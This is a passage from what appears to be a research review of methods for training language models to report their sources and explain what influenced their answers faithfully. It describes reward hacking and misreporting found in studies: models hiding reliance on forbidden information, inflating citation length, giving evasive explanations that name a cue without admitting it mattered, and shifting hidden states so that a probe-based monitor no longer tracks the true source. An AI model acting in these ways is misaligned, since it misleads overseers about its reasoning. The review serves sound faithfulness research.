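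The reward measures how much the cited text could affect the probability of the answer, not which source the model used. This is consistent with how weakly necessity and sufficiency matched the intervention labels.

*SelfCite* used an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to cite sentences in long documents. For each statement the model wrote, it sampled ten possible citations, and the one with the highest reward replaced the original, a method called best-of-N selection. The researchers then trained the model on about 2,000 pairs of responses to prefer the response with the selected citations.

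| Method | Average citation F1 on five tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Best-of-N selection | 77.5 |
| Training on pairs | 77.9 |
| Training, then best-of-N selection | 79.1 |

A reward based on removing text, like the one in *SelfCite*, can clearly improve how well a model's citations support its statements. Whether it also improves faithfulness, meaning that the model cites the sources it used, remains untested. *SelfCite* presents the method as teaching faithfulness, but its scores come from GPT-4o judging whether the cited text supported each statement, so they measure only correctness.

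The training pairs also limited what the model could learn. Both responses in a pair contained the same statements and differed only in their citations, so the pairs taught the model what to cite after writing a statement but did not reward it for changing how it produced the statement.

Training also taught the model a shortcut, which was to write longer citations. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, perhaps partly because citing every copy of a fact raises the reward. When the researchers trained directly on pairs of selected and original citations, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA, one of the five tasks, fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They then added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs, so that length no longer distinguished the better response, and F1 rose to 71.5. But with four times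 as many pairs, citations grew to 195.2 tokens even with this correction, and F1 dropped back to 64.4.

*REFACT* (2026) uses a reward similar to the sufficiency term, which checks whether the cited content can answer the question. Adding this reward gave the best average results on two sizes of Qwen3. It too can favour a passage the model could have used over the source it did use.

### Rewards from preferences

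Many developers train models on preferences between responses, as judged by people or by a reward model trained to imitate them. The judge usually sees only the text. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested how this training affects a model's explanations when the model is not supposed to use some of the information in its prompt (*Truthful or Fabricated?*).

The experiments used two settings, Math Book and BiasQA. In Math Book, the prompt contained a multiple-choice algebra problem, a "math book" that included the problem's solution, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and the instruction was not to rely on stereotypes. In both settings, the model explained its reasoning before it answered.

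Reward models gave the model a reason to hide that it had used the solutions. When the prompt forbade using them, a correct answer scored lower if the model said it had used them than if it didn't mention them. Without that instruction, correct answers scored highly either way.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the forbidden information had affected an answer by removing it and running the model again. They replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer was correct (or stereotypical, in BiasQA) only when the information was present, and the explanation didn't acknowledge using it.

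They first used a reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the gain was legitimate, because selection also raised accuracy from 56.4% to 78.6% when the prompt didn't include the solution. The evidence of greater reliance on the forbidden information is clearer in BiasQA, where the gap in stereotypical answers between prompts with and without the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

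They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, the reward model ranked ten responses, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses formed a training pair.

To fix this, they gave the reward model the result of the removal test. If the test indicated that the solution had influenced the answer, they added a sentence to the response before scoring it: "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." For BiasQA, they used a similar sentence about stereotypes. In one version, they added the disclaimer whenever removal changed the answer, and in a stricter version, only if the original answer was correct or stereotypical and the new one was not.

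The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, both for a single response and for the majority of 16 responses.

| Training | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| **8B reward model** | | | | |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Disclaimer if the answer changed | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
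| Stricter disclaimer | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| **27B reward model** | | | | |
| Ordinary DPO | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Disclaimer if the answer changed | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Stricter disclaimer | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary DPO increased unfaithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were in BiasQA with the smaller reward model. Adding a disclaimer gave a lower rate of unfaithful explanations than ordinary DPO in 14 of 16 comparisons, and in BiasQA it often cut the rate by half or more. The effect was weak in Math Book. For majority answers, even the stricter version produced more unfaithful explanations than the untrained model.

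Ferreira and colleagues also tried adding the disclaimer to every response during best-of-N selection, but this had little effect. The benefit therefore depended on telling the reward model which responses had relied on the forbidden information.

That information was imperfect. Replacing the solution lowered the untrained model's accuracy on single responses by 18.1 points, but 24.8% of its explanations counted as unfaithful. Both figures can be right only if the model answered at least 6.7% of the problems correctly only after the solution was replaced. Some answers evidently change for reasons unrelated to the solution, so some of the explanations counted as unfaithful may have been accurate.

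The disclaimer also doesn't reward honesty directly. Ferreira and colleagues added it whether or not the explanation already admitted using the forbidden information, so admitting it didn't protect the model from a lower score. A model could do better by ignoring the information. In Math Book, training with the disclaimer didn't consistently increase admissions. With the larger reward model, they fell from 4.3% of single responses under ordinary DPO to 3.1% and 2.9% under the two versions with the disclaimer.

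Discouraging the use of a source makes sense when the user has forbidden it, but answering from memory is often acceptable. If developers added "I answered from memory" to such responses, a reward model that gave higher scores to answers from documents would score them lower even when the statement was true. To encourage truthful reports, the reward would have to compare the model's own statement with the result of the removal test, as rewards for naming influential factors do.

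## Training explanations to match measured influence

Several research groups have trained models by comparing what a model says about its answer with the result of an experiment on that answer, but none have trained source reports. In most of this work, the possible influence is a hint or an extra word in the prompt, rather than a document as in the France example. The label records whether the answer changes when the researchers add or remove that hint or word.

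### Learning to predict the result of an experiment

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to predict such results. They call the model they study the target and the model that learns to describe it the explainer. For each question q about a target M, they run an experiment or another interpretability procedure T, and its result T(M, q) serves as the correct explanation. Training lowers the average over all questions of

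−log p(T(M, q) | q),

where p is the probability that the explainer gives to that text. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a measured result as the wanted output. They ask three kinds of question:

- What does a direction in the target's hidden states represent? The researchers put the vector itself into the explainer's input, where the vector for a word would normally go. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
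- How does the output change if they replace an activation? While the target completes "Paris is the capital of", they copy in an activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
- How does the answer change if they remove part of the input? They add a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. The explainer predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and what it would then be.

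Removing a hint is the closest of these to removing a document. The table gives the share of exact matches, where both parts of the prediction are right, when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model's score of 8.9% looks too low. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and when the answer stayed the same, it named that answer correctly in 96.4% of cases. If about half the hints had no effect, as Li and colleagues intended, it should have scored around 40% or more. Training still clearly improved the yes-or-no part of the prediction, raising macro-F1 from 44.4 to 87.0.

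The explainer predicts how the target would answer the multiple-choice question with and without the hint, but it doesn't answer the question itself first. A source report describes an answer that the model has already given, so this training doesn't test whether a model can use the trace that an earlier answer left in its cache.

The label is also narrower than provenance, because removing a hint changes nothing if the target would have chosen the same answer anyway. A model trained in the same way to report whether removing a document would change its answer would learn to say "my own knowledge" whenever it could have answered unaided. That report would usually have been wrong for Qwen2.5-7B in the substitution experiment by Abbas and colleagues.

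### Why the target stays frozen

Li and colleagues keep the target model fixed and train only the explainer, so the labels stay constant and training can't improve agreement by changing the model they describe. If one set of weights played both roles and the researchers recomputed the labels during training, the model could learn to ignore every hint, and "the output would remain unchanged" would always be right. Li and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want the model to change in this way, since they could write a description of good behaviour and train the model to fit it. But source reports are meant to describe which sources the model already uses, so training shouldn't change that unless the developers want it to.

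Freezing the target also has a drawback. The explainer's statements describe the model it started from, whose answers may differ from the explainer's own after training. Li and colleagues accept that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. A developer who deploys the explainer would have to repeat the experiments on it to find out whether its statements are still true of itself.

### Privileged access

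Li and colleagues also hypothesize that models have privileged access to their own computations: a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. Whether this privileged access hypothesis is true matters for provenance because an outside model that reads only the conversation can at best make an informed guess about the source.

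The 25-point gap between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on removed hints may be weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama can't do this as well, because it knows different things and makes different mistakes. Qwen's advantage here doesn't require access to any record of a computation. The gap was also much smaller when Llama was the target. Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%, and their macro-F1 scores on the yes-or-no part were 74.2 and 71.3.

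The results for replaced activations raise a similar doubt. Li and colleagues trained one version of the Qwen explainer without showing it the inserted activation. It scored 59.9%, still above the 54.1% that Llama reached with the activation. Most of Qwen's advantage on this task therefore didn't come from reading the activation.

Describing directions is a better test, because the explainer has to interpret a vector taken from the target. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target, its own descriptions of whole activations scored 49.7, while Qwen3-8B's scored 21.1. The score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activations and those that a description predicts. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar hidden states, scored 49.3, so any model whose internals resemble the target's seems to have the advantage. This would help a developer who keeps a frozen copy of a model,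 since a lightly fine-tuned version might still interpret the copy's states well.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the error in 1 of 30. They turned each edit into a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the answer, and trained the model to answer it after its original response.

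To test for privileged access, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other. In both directions, the outside model did as well as the model predicting its own behaviour. In the main experiments, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript. The trained models had apparently learned roughly what a capable outside reader can infer from the text.

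Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 three tools that read the target's activations, but none improved its predictions. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. One tool describes activations in plain language, and its output stated that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. These tools are general-purpose, so a probe trained specifically on provenance might do better.

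Other evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanation was a better guide to its behaviour on related questions than an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The experiment used no special training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a negative result in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

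Privileged access may thus exist for some questions and not others. It matters most for source reports when the source can't be inferred from the text, and none of these experiments isolates that case.

### Explanations built from single words

A model can express the same information in several forms. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested whether training on one form improves the others. The experiments used two sizes of the Tulu-2 model and three tasks: judging the sentiment of a post, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying the topic of a news headline.

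To build the training explanations, they blanked out each word w of an input x in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's prediction ŷ:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w).

They then wrote three explanations around the word with the highest I. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the attribution style names "hate". The redaction style repeats the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and the counterfactual style changes it to "I love waking up early". After training, they edited new inputs in the way each explanation implied, and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's prediction changed. These are the shares of faithful explanations on the sentiment task:

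| Style | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Redaction | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Counterfactual | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training on explanations improved 15 of 18 scores across all tasks, styles and sizes. Training on correct answers to the three tasks mostly left the scores unchanged or lowered them, so the gain came from the explanations, not from extra practice at classification.

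The attribution and redaction styles could hardly have scored much higher than 30%. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training scored only 34.2% for the 7B model and 30.4% for the 13B model. The sentiment task has two labels, so if removing any single word changes the prediction, removing the word with the highest I must change it too. Roughly two-thirds of the predictions therefore didn't depend on any single word, much as an answer stated in several places doesn't depend on any one of them. The trained models came fairly close to this limit, although training may have moved it by changing how they classify.

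Training in one style generally improved the others. A model trained only to name the important word also became better at blanking out or replacing the right word. Transfer to new tasks was reliable only for the attribution style, and the gains were small. After training on sentiment, the 13B model's scores rose by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence task and 4.4 on news topics. But the words it named fit the new task, such as "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines instead of "hate" and "love".

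The transfer between styles gives some hope that training source reports could also improve inline citations. But all three styles require the same information (which word matters most), while reports and citations may each require different information.

### A reward for mentioning what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on two yes-or-no measurements, influence and mention.

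In their running example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. It answers "to be helpful". The researchers then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and ask again. If the answer is now "to take credit", the word influenced the decision, and the new explanation should mention it. With I = 1 if the answer changed and M = 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted factor, the reward is

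r = 1 if M = I, and r = 0 otherwise.

The reward penalises a model for leaving out a factor that mattered and for mentioning one that didn't, but not for being influenced.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes 16 explanations of the same answer, and each explanation's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose the word influenced the answer and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. If none of them mentions the word, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

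A high average reward can be misleading. Suppose a model explains 100 answers as follows:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Factor didn't change the answer | 15 | 45 |

Mention and influence agree in 75 cases, so the mean reward is 0.75. A model that never mentions anything would earn 0.60 on the same cases, although its explanations carry no information about influence. Cheah and colleagues therefore evaluate models by the correlation between I and M, called the phi correlation. If a, b, c and d are the four counts, read row by row,

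φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

Here φ = (30 × 45 − 10 × 15) / √(40 × 60 × 45 × 55) = 1,200 / 2,437, or about 0.49. For the silent model, the numerator and denominator are both zero, a case Cheah and colleagues treat as no correlation.

They also balance the data so that the factor changed the answer in half the cases. Always mentioning the factor and never mentioning it then both score 0.5. On balanced data, a positive correlation φ between influence and mention means that the two agree in at most (1 + φ)/2 of cases. The best test correlation on tasks used in training was 0.664, so the two agreed in at most 83% of cases.

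### What transferred and what did not

Cheah and colleagues used two kinds of factor: random words, such as "secretly", and opinions that always favoured a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They trained separate models on each kind, using two question sets, and tested them on new examples and on two question sets not used in training.

| Model and factor | Same tasks, before | Same tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
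|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The standout score of 0.691 comes from one model and one kind of factor. On new tasks, Llama's score on opinions fell by more than half, and training on random words hardly helped either model.

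Opinions may have transferred better because the model could learn a simple rule: mention the teacher if its answer matches the teacher's. The model sees both the opinion and its own answer when it writes the explanation, so it can follow this rule without any access to its earlier computation. The rule would earn most of the reward on any task because the opinion is wrong by design, and a model that agrees with it would usually have answered differently without it. The rule doesn't work for random words, which don't suggest an answer.

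The equivalent rule for sources is to report "the document" whenever the answer appears in it. This works when the document says "Tokyo" but not when it says "Paris", which the model might have answered anyway. Karvonen and colleagues used a hint test that rules out this shortcut. In half of the cases, the hint changed the model's answer, and in the other half it agreed with what the model would have answered without it. The answer normally matches the hint in both groups, so the model has to judge whether it needed the hint. Their trained models improved on this test without having trained on hints, but they only approached or matched Opus 4.8, which had only the text.

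Training on one kind of factor transferred weakly to the other. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama, trained on random words, reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions, and they take this as a sign that it had learned a general rule linking influence to mention. In their results table, however, 0.178 is the correlation on random words after training on opinions, up from 0.048 before training. Training on random words raised Llama's correlation on opinions from 0.038 to 0.057. Qwen showed little transfer in either direction on the tasks used in training.

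In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) found similar limits with larger models. They rewarded chains of reasoning that let a second model predict whether a planted cue had changed the answer. For gpt-oss-120b, the second model's score rose by 35 points. The training also worked for cues the model hadn't seen, but not for cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. When they applied the method to ordinary variations of a question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the gain was only 2 points.

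When no sample earns a reward, Hase and Potts have the model rewrite reasoning that omits an influential cue so that it states the cue's influence, then train on the rewritten version. This was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. For source reports, it would help with a model that always names the document, because sampling more reports from that model would produce no alternative to reinforce.

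### Predicting an influence without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted factor had changed their decision. In their results table, the correlation between Qwen3-8B's predictions and the true influence reached 0.552 for random words and 0.592 for opinions, but on new tasks it was only 0.115 and 0.132. Llama's results are harder to interpret. In the table, the models with the best scores on each kind of factor were trained on the other kind, perhaps because two rows are switched. The supervised scores quoted in the text for opinions are also identical to the reinforcement learning scores.

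When these models had to explain their decisions in their own words, they failed to disclose the influences they had learned to detect. They often gave generic answers, such as that the word had no effect on the decision. This fits the evidence from Zou and colleagues that noticing a change and naming it depend on different components. A simpler explanation may be that training a model to write "yes" or "no" gives it little practice in writing explanations. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model which answers "Did you use the document?" correctly will describe its sources as accurately in its own words.

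### Checks for gaming the reward

Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways a model could earn the reward without giving better explanations. It might write less to avoid mentioning a harmless factor by accident, or copy long parts of the prompt so that the inserted factor was bound to appear. They measured the length of each explanation and the share of its words that also occurred in the prompt.

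The explanations became shorter, particularly when they mentioned no factor. Cheah and colleagues describe this as risk-averse and note that short explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs. Overlap with the prompt didn't rise significantly when the models correctly mentioned an influential factor, so they weren't copying the prompt wholesale.

Neither check covers a more basic weakness: the model can mention the inserted word without admitting that it influenced the answer. The researchers detect mentions by searching for forms of that word. In one of their examples, the prompt includes a colleague's opinion that the answer is C, and the trained Qwen3-8B switches to C. In its explanation, the model argues for C on other grounds and then adds, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This earns the full reward, although the model says only that the colleague is right,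 not that the colleague's opinion influenced its answer. "My colleague's opinion did not affect me" would also earn the full reward. The keyword method in Young's hint experiments had the same weakness.

A source report is easier to score than a free-text explanation because the model has to choose between "the document" and "my own knowledge". If developers reward free-text explanations, a sentence such as "The document confirms that the capital is Paris" could pass as a report that the answer came from the document, when it means only that the document supports the answer.

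### When the labels describe an older model

The labels could also go out of date as the model changes. Cheah and colleagues write that they computed influence once, from the initial model, but elsewhere they describe generating new answers at every training step. They also describe the evaluation in two ways, comparing explanations with the trained model's current decisions in one place and with the original model's in another. If they used the original decisions, the final scores may not describe the trained model. If they used the current ones, part of the gain may come from decisions that drifted toward the old labels. They raise this possibility but didn't measure the drift.

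The method limits this problem by computing the training loss only on the explanation, which the model writes after the researchers have put its answer into the prompt. Training therefore does not reward the model for changing a decision to suit an explanation. This is weaker protection than freezing the target, because the same weights produce both decisions and explanations, so training the explanation can change later decisions as a side effect.

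Hase and Potts run the model again before each round of training, so the labels match its current behaviour. They also train it on many of its own answers to the questions without cues, to keep those answers stable. Updating the labels allows the model's behaviour and explanations to change together, so someone still has to check whether the model became more open about its influences or just easier to predict.

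### A reward that changed little

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded a different kind of faithfulness. They wanted a model's decision to depend on its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B reads a conversation among several people and decides whether to speak or stay silent, which is the right choice about 87% of the time. The reward was

r = 1 + 0.3 × dep if the decision is correct, and r = 0 otherwise,

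where dep is 1 if the model decides differently after its full reasoning than after only part of it.

Training with this reward had no measurable benefit. Macro-F1 for the decisions was 0.536 before training, 0.520 with a reward for accuracy alone, and 0.549 and 0.500 with two versions of the new reward. These differences are within the variation between training runs. Dependence on the reasoning didn't increase either.

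The way they measured dependence explains this. In the untrained model, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Much of the effect came from disturbing the usual format, which pushed the model toward speaking almost every time. Only the 12.6-point difference reflects the content of the first half of the reasoning. Training rewarded any change in the decision, so a model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content.

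After training, this difference was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs with the new reward, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs with the accuracy reward. All six are below the untrained model's 12.6. The new reward looks slightly better on average, but the accuracy runs alone differ by 18 points, so three runs of each are too few to tell. Cheah and colleagues report intervals based on resampling the test examples, which don't capture this variation between runs. Their largest gains are probably too big to be explained by it, but the 0.178 gain for transfer might not be.

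Mendi and Bent also show that GRPO can easily lose its training signal. In their original set-up, all the samples within a group received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. More varied sampling cut this to about 3 in 16, but accuracy stopped improving at the same level. They kept probes out of the reward so that they could still use the probes to check the result.

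### Balancing the data for source reports

A developer could apply the influence-mention reward to sources by replacing I with an intervention label, so that the model earns 1 when its report names the labelled source. The main practical difficulty is that answers from memory are rare. At the rate Abbas and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B, a model that always reports "the document" would have a mean reward of 0.92, though its reports would have no correlation with the labels. Balancing the data solves this but requires many more labels. Only 35 of the 426 claims Abbas and colleagues labelled are from memory, so a balanced set would contain only 70 claims. Cheah and colleagues trained on 6,000 cases. A balanced set of that size would need 3,000 claims from memory, and a developer would have to label about 36,500 claims to find that many at the same rate.

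Balanced training can also make a model report memory too often. Mendi and Bent saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to decide when to speak. Macro-F1 was 0.455 with training data that matched the real frequency of 13%, but 0.357 with balanced data, although the model could still rank the cases about as well as before training. Suppose a model learns to report the source correctly for 83% of answers from each source, the most that a correlation of 0.664 allows on balanced data. If 8.2% of its answers in actual use come from memory, only 30% of its "my own knowledge" reports would be true. Further training on the natural mixture might correct the balance but would also bring back the high reward for always naming the document.

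## What happens when a reading of the internals becomes the reward

Intervention labels are hard to collect in large numbers. A probe gives a reading for every answer with almost no extra computation, so a developer could use it to score as many source reports as training needs.

Write Z for the source the model used, S for the source the signal indicates and R for the source the model reports, as before. If θ stands for the model's weights, training tries to maximise

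J(θ) = E[r_task + λA], with A = 1 if R = S and A = 0 otherwise.

Here E is the average over questions and the model's sampled responses, r_task scores the answer, and λ is the weight on agreement. Suppose r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.5. A correct answer gets a total reward of 1.5 if the report matches and 1 if it doesn't, while a wrong answer with a matching report gets 0.5. With any λ below 1, correct answers always get a higher reward than wrong ones.

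### How agreement can rise

Suppose that in the France case the model answers "Paris" from its weights, the signal correctly indicates the weights, and the model reports "the document". Agreement is 0. Training can raise it to 1 in four ways:

| What training changes | Source used (Z) | Signal (S) | Report (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | weights | weights | document |
| The report becomes true | weights | weights | weights |
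| The model switches source | document | document | document |
| The hidden states shift | weights | document | document |
| The report follows a surface cue | weights | weights | weights |

If the model switches sources, its report is true, but training has changed how it answers. A company whose chatbot should follow a policy document might welcome this. The change is less welcome when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right, although the task reward discourages switching in those cases.

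If the hidden states shift, the provenance signal decouples from the model's actual sources, so it now matches the model's report even though the report is as false as it was before training.

In this example, a report that follows a surface cue looks the same as a true report, because Paris is a famous fact and the model did recall it. The two differ when the model reads a famous fact from the document or recalls an obscure one. Counts from Abbas and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B suggest how much reward a model could earn by following such a cue. The model could produce the value unaided for 29 of 35 claims from memory and 191 of 390 claims from the passages. If it reported "my own knowledge" whenever it knew the value, and the passage otherwise, its report would agree with a perfect signal in 67% of cases, given equal numbers of claims from each source (83% of the claims from memory and 51%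 of those from the passages). It would do so without using any information about which source it had drawn on.

The table also assumes that the signal starts out correct. If it is wrong, the reward can train the model to repeat the signal's errors in its reports. Suppose the model can always identify which source it used, and the signal indicates memory for a share t of answers from memory and a share f of answers from the document. After answering from memory, the model receives the agreement reward with probability t if it reports memory and 1 − t if it reports the document. Correct reports about answers from memory therefore get a higher expected reward only if t > 1/2. For answers from the document, the condition is f < 1/2.

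A detector that catches half of the claims from memory, as in the earlier precision example, gives this model no incentive to report that it used its memory. Better average accuracy doesn't remove the problem. If the signal is usually wrong about one kind of fact, such as company names, and the model can recognise that kind, it gets more reward by misreporting the source of those facts.

### What the gradient changes directly

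Reinforcement learning and a loss computed through the probe both use the reading, but they act on the model differently. Write y for a whole response, including the report, and π_θ(y | x) for its probability given the prompt x. If the reward r(y) doesn't depend on θ, the slope of the expected reward is

∇ Σ π_θ(y | x) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)],

because ∇π = π ∇ log π. This is the policy-gradient formula. The reward appears only as a number that determines how strongly to raise or lower the probability of a response. The formula contains no derivative of the reward, so it gives no direction in which to move a hidden state to improve the reading.

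When the probe reads the model in training, the reward does depend on θ. If the reward uses the probe's probability instead of a yes-or-no label, the slope has a second term:

∇J = E[r_θ(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇r_θ(y)].

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed number and leaves this second term out. A developer can put it in by differentiating through the probe. For a probe p = σ(w·h + b), where p is the probability that the answer came from memory,

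∇_θ p = p(1 − p)(∂h/∂θ)ᵀ w.

The gradient acts directly on the hidden state h along the probe's direction w. If the model reports "the document" and the loss penalises a high probe output p, each training step reduces w·h for that answer. The gradient has no term for the source the model used, and the hidden state may not have to move far. If p = 0.8, then w·h + b = 1.39, and moving h by 1.39/‖w‖ in the direction opposite to w lowers p to 0.5. The answer may stay the same if later layers make little use of w.

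Indirect pressure remains even without the second term, partly because the hidden states depend on the text. Suppose the model always reports "the document" and has two ways of wording a correct answer. The signal indicates the weights for the first wording and the document for the second. With λ = 0.5, the first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 1.5, so training favours the wording whose signal matches the report, whether or not the model used the document for it.

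A developer can prevent that kind of selection by fixing the answer and sampling only the reports, as Cheah and colleagues did with explanations. If the probe reads the states at the answer, all the reports in a group share one reading, so their rewards can differ only because of the source each report names.

The same weights produce the reports and the hidden states, so an update to the reports can shift the hidden states on later questions. The policy gradient doesn't steer these shifts towards making the signal agree with the reports, but it doesn't correct them either. If the signal drifts until it indicates the document for every answer, a model that always reports "the document" earns the full reward and learns nothing more from it.

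A frozen copy prevents this drift from affecting the reading, because the copy's weights don't change. Training can then change the reading only by changing the text the copy processes.

### Training against false claims with a frozen copy

The closest experiments trained models to make fewer false claims, write less toxic text or answer honestly. None of them trained source reports.

In February 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on questions that call for long answers full of facts. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims in Gemma's answers with web search, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's hidden states. Training worked as follows:

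1. One probe locates the claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false.
2. When that probability is high, the model sees the claim again in a separate prompt. It decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
3. A frozen copy of the original model processes this response. A third probe on the copy's hidden states scores retractions, and a fourth scores corrections.
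4. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic.

Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every response.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on what happens after training:

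| Where the reduction comes from | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Inserting corrections makes the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve individual claims | 13 |

The trained model alone accounts for only the first 10 points of the 58% reduction. The rest requires running the probes while the model answers. Reaching the full 58% also requires the model to write 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, and the reward probes help choose among them. When Prasad and colleagues kept the corrections out of the answer itself, the reduction was 31%.

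Some of the largest gain also doesn't need training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post about the same work, reports that inserting corrections gave a 24.9-point reduction with the original model.

The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by making fewer claims. One weakness is that Gemini with web search supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes it made would affect both. Prasad and colleagues also audited the results by hand.

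### Whether the probes still worked

In one training run, Prasad and colleagues found that the reward probes were about as good at choosing retractions and corrections when they read the trained model as when they read the original. The probes that flag false claims also worked on the trained model. With corrections inserted, 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of the false claims.

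Goodfire concludes that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment doesn't really compare the two, because the reward came from the frozen copy and a change in the trained model's representations could not have increased it. The probes still worked after about 360 steps of training, which shows that the training had only small side effects on the states they read. This is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the reward came from the model being trained. Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point".

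Gemini's own checks showed that the share of successful retractions and corrections rose during training. This is evidence against the possibility that the model learned to write text that the frozen probe scored too highly.

Prasad and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the best of 256 responses to flagged claims, using either the probes' scores or the original Gemma's ratings of its own responses from 1 to 10. Choosing by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's hidden states contained useful information that its written ratings left out. This is encouraging for source reports, because a provenance reward would try to close the same kind of gap.

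### Training against toxicity through a probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (October 2025), Wehner and Fritz tested both kinds of training, one that uses a probe to choose between texts and one that differentiates through the probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic online comments. Their probe was a logistic classifier on the hidden states at layer 20, averaged over the response.

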